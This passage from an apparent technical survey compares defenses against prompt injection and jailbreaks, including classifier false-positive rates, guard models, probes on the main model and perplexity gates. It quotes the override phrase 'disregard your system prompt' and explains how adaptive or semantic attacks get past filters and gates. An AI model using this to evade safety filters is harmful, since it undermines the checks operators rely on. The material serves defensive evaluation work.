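Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the harmless prompts from public collections, and references to systems, tools or context appeared in 39.2%. The classifier assigned a 72% probability of being an attack to a harmless question about why "disregard your system prompt" would be a risky phrase in a legal research tool. It assigned 85% to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists such attacks.

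A fixed list of suspicious phrases had the same weakness. It caught only 3.5% of attacks in the familiar test set but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts.

The fine-tuned models have no comparable list of coefficients, so Shire and Kim could not show that these models rely on the same words. But the models make similar errors, and raising the threshold doesn't remove them. One trained version of DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the harmless security-related prompts a probability of at least 90%. Across all the thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on the familiar test, the lowest average false-positive rate on the prompts from public collections was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-frequency classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

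Adding training data helped only with prompts similar to the added ones. Shire and Kim retrained the fine-tuned models with 419 extra harmless prompts that used security language. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but hardly changed on prompts from public collections, going from 31.4% to 31.0%. They did not test whether adding examples similar to the public prompts would have lowered the second rate more.

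The format of a prompt also affects false alarms. When Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the same security-related set and wrapped them in JSON (a common data format), surrounded them with other text or added an official-looking prefix, all three detectors flagged roughly 80% of them. AI agents receive a lot of text in JSON, so an operator should include such text when measuring false alarms.

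These rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they do not predict the rate on ordinary traffic. A support service for programmers would receive many more such prompts than a recipe website.

### Results with less training data

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained their detectors on only 694 prompts. They tested a word-frequency classifier, a linear classifier that uses embeddings, and two fine-tuned models. The first figure in each cell is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts, and the second is the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

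| Test prompts | Word frequency | Embeddings | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 / 28% | 0.83 / 51% | 0.95 / 55% | 0.93 / 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50 / 11% | 0.72 / 19% | 0.75 / 44% | 0.75 / 34% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with attack-like words | 0.81 / 23% | 0.61 / 1% | 0.64 / 11% | 0.73 / 35% |
| A standard set of injections and harmless prompts | 0.67 / 4% | 0.72 / 6% | 0.64 / 10% | 0.64 / 10% |

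The word-frequency classifier had the highest macro-F1 only on the set with attack-like harmless prompts. Akinrele and Gowda think the wording of the attacks in this set makes them easy to recognise. Even there, DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, though its result varied widely between the three training runs. At that rate, all four detectors missed more than half of the attacks on every unfamiliar set. The 1% figures for familiar prompts are rough because the test had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is a 2.5% false-positive rate.

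Akinrele and Gowda also gave the word-frequency classifier extra signals for explicit attack phrases, such as references to system prompts. On the set with attack-like harmless prompts, macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 54% to 5%. The same phrases in harmless prompts probably triggered the extra signals.

The word-frequency classifier did much worse on familiar prompts here than in *PIDS-Bench*. The datasets and measures differ, but the amount of training data is a likely reason, since Shire and Kim used about 39 times as many prompts. A word-frequency classifier learns about each word separately, while a pretrained model already treats words with similar meanings alike. A fine-tuned model is usually the better choice when only a few hundred examples are available. With tens of thousands, a word-frequency classifier is a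 useful baseline that a detector that needs more compute should beat.

### Guard models against jailbreaks

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests six filters against ten jailbreak methods. It also measures the filters' errors on plain harmful requests and on harmless requests about the same topics. The filters check both the prompt and the model's answer where they can.

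| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 seconds |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 seconds |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% | 7.22 seconds |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 seconds |

The study's text gives some of these times in milliseconds, but seconds are much more plausible for a reasoning model such as o3.

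Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak method they tested can be detected by at least one filter. This is weaker than it sounds, because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless request. A system that blocked every prompt flagged by any filter would have blocked everything.

The results for o3 are better evidence. For each combination of jailbreak method and target model, at most 9% of the prompts got past its checks on both the prompt and the answer. However, o3 flagged 14% of the harmless requests and cost about one US cent per item. Llama Guard was much faster and raised fewer false alarms, but it missed 0% to 48% of the jailbreak prompts, depending on the method and the target model.

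The harmless requests were chosen to be difficult (one asked for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party), so an operator should expect fewer false alarms on everyday questions.

Learned filters also do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Without a filter, one automated attack succeeded 97.6% of the time against Mistral-7B. OpenAI's moderation service cut this to 28.4% when the attack ignored the filter. When the attack adapted to the filter, the success rate rose to 88.3%, and the average number of rounds per attempt rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. Learned classifiers therefore need to be tested against adaptive attackers, just as perplexity filters do.

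### Probes on the main model

A guard model has to process the whole prompt again after, or alongside, the main model. A probe avoids this by using numbers that the main model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

If the main model has 70 billion parameters and represents each token with 8,000 numbers, it needs about 140 billion operations per token, while the probe needs about 16,000. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the system, while a separate classifier as capable as the main model could double it. The review also reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published similar designs for practical probes in January 2026.

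In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised running costs by about 25%. Its best method of reusing the main model's computation added only as much computation as one more layer of the model, which would be a little over 1% in a model with 80 layers.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check prompts and answers for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version required 23.7% more compute and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak.

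*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes the new version, which uses 40 times less computation than a baseline classifier that examines the prompt and answer together. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions with as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Some attacks may still have worked on some of the questions. The 40-fold saving can't be applied to the first version's 23.7%, because it was measured against a different system.

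*Constitutional Classifiers++* also compares probes with separate classifiers. The tests used about 7,000 jailbreak conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each detector was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs. The best linear probe was nearly as robust as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining probes with separate classifiers worked better still. A probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed.

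Probes take little compute to run, but building them can take considerable work. Anthropic trained its probes on scores from a much larger classifier, which it had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. A probe also works only with the model it was built for, so the developer may have to retrain it after updating the model. Customers of a commercial service usually can't build one.

### Saving guard calls with a gate

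An operator who can't afford to run a guard model on every prompt can use a cheap detector as a gate. The gate scores every prompt and sends only those above a threshold to the guard. The average time per prompt is

gate time + (share of prompts forwarded × guard time).

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this arrangement with their running total of token entropies and two versions of Llama Guard on a stream of 17,297 prompts, including 724 suffix attacks. The two versions of Llama Guard took 0.55 and 0.51 seconds per prompt.

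| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 on every prompt | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | None |
| Whole-prompt perplexity, then Llama Guard 1 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.0% |
| Windowed perplexity, then Llama Guard 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| Running total, then Llama Guard 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 on every prompt | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | None |
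| Windowed perplexity, then Llama Guard 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| Running total, then Llama Guard 2 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

Running Llama Guard 1 on the whole stream would take about 2.6 hours at 0.55 seconds per prompt. The running total saved 7,301 calls, which would reduce the time to about 1.5 hours.

Adding the gate raised F1 slightly even though the system caught fewer attacks. Based on the rounded figures, Llama Guard 1 alone caught about 615 attacks and raised about 184 false alarms, while the gated system caught about 594 and raised about 139. An operator who cares more about missed attacks than about false alarms might reject this trade despite the higher F1.

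The savings of 34% to 42% are also on the high side. When thresholds tied for the best F1 after rounding, Alshaalan and Rodrigues reported the one that saved the most calls. The threshold with the highest unrounded F1 saved 22.3% with Llama Guard 1 and 16.7% with Llama Guard 2. They compared these thresholds on the same stream, so savings on new traffic could differ. But they had selected harmless prompts with unusually high perplexity, which put the perplexity gates at a disadvantage.

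A gate saves time only if it is much faster than the guard. In this test, a gate that avoided 42.2% of calls to a guard taking 0.55 seconds would break even at 0.23 seconds per prompt. The running total takes almost no extra time because it uses probabilities from the main model. NVIDIA's perplexity checks take 0.115 seconds on a GPU, which would use up half the saving, and on an ordinary processor they would make the system slower. If Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds, as Xin and colleagues measured on their setup, the perplexity checks would take longer than the guard even on a GPU.

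### Attacks that never reach the guard

The guard can't catch an attack that the gate doesn't forward. The system's recall is therefore

system recall = (share of attacks forwarded) × (share of forwarded attacks that the guard catches).

A perfect guard behind a gate that forwards 80% of attacks still misses 20% of them.

The only attacks in the stream were suffix attacks. Semantic jailbreaks have no suffix for the running total to detect, so it may forward them at the same rate as harmless prompts. At the threshold that saved 42.2% of calls, it would then forward about 56% of them.

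Suppose a service receives 200 suffix attacks and 800 semantic jailbreaks, and the guard alone would catch 85% of the suffix attacks and 80% of the jailbreaks.

| Type of attack | Number | Caught by the guard alone | Caught with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks | 200 | 170 | about 164 |
| Semantic jailbreaks | 800 | 640 | about 358 |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 | about 522 |

With the gate in place, the service misses only six suffix attacks but more than 280 jailbreaks that the guard would have caught. A higher threshold would save more guard calls but miss more jailbreaks. Testing only on suffix attacks would not show these missed jailbreaks.

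A gate should respond to every kind of attack the guard is meant to catch. A probe trained on the same kinds of harm as the guard is a better candidate than perplexity, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests probes for this role. To test the gate, an operator can send the guard a random sample of the prompts the gate would have held back. If the guard flags many of them, the threshold is too high or the gate is unsuitable.

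### Flagging a prompt if either detector fires

The operator can instead run both detectors on every prompt and flag it if either one fires. The guard then still checks every fluent jailbreak, while the statistic may catch a suffix that the guard misses. If the detectors catch shares r and s of the attacks and their errors are independent, together they catch

1 − (1 − r)(1 − s).

The same formula gives the combined false-positive rate. If the system flags a prompt only when both detectors fire, as with a gate, each combined rate is instead the product of the two separate rates.

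In a separate test with similarly unusual harmless prompts, the running total caught 84% of attacks and flagged 18% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 1 caught 85% of the attacks in the stream and flagged about 1.1% of the harmless prompts. The table combines these rates assuming the errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 85% | 1.1% |
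| Flag only if both fire | 71% | 0.2% |
| Flag if either fires | 98% | 19% |

In the stream of 17,297 prompts, flagging a prompt when either detector fires would catch about 90 more attacks than the guard alone, but it would add nearly 3,000 false alarms. Requiring both to fire gives 71%, which is lower than the 82% in the gating test because a gate can use a much lower threshold. A gate's false alarms lead only to an extra call to the guard, whereas a detector that can flag prompts by itself needs a very low false-positive rate.

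NVIDIA's check for gibberish is better suited to flagging prompts by itself. At its reported false-positive rate of 0.04%, it would add about seven false alarms on the 16,573 harmless prompts, though it would raise more on code and non-English text. It would catch few of the fluent suffixes, but any gibberish it caught that the guard missed would be a gain. This arrangement saves little computation, because the guard still has to check every prompt the statistic doesn't flag.

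A gate reduces the compute spent on the guard but may miss attacks. Flagging a prompt if either detector fires catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If the operator can run the guard on every prompt, a strict perplexity check is a useful addition to it but a poor gate.

### What to pair with each statistic

The same question arises in the other jobs, where the cheap method also covers only part of the problem.

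| Job | What the cheap statistic is good for | What it misses | What to pair it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding adversarial suffixes | Windowed perplexity catches gibberish from automated search | Semantic jailbreaks and suffixes adapted to the filter | A guard model or probe that checks every prompt |
| Finding encoded prompts | Characters per token reveal English in Base64 or a simple cipher | Short encoded passages and encoded text in some other languages | A program that decodes the text, then a guard model |
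| Finding test questions in training data | N-gram matching finds exact and nearly exact copies | Paraphrases, translations and different problems with the same solution | Embedding search with a language model as judge |
| Inferring whether a model was trained on a text | Loss and zlib scores can reveal recent, repeated training | Most text that the model saw once in a large collection | A matched comparison set and tests on many texts together |
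| Stopping memorised output | An n-gram index blocks word-for-word copying of indexed text | Near-copies and reworded personal details | Fuzzy matching and a detector of personal data |
| Detecting changes in inputs | Histograms of perplexity or n-grams show changes in style and format | Changes in the right answer or in the model itself | A language detector and regular human labels |
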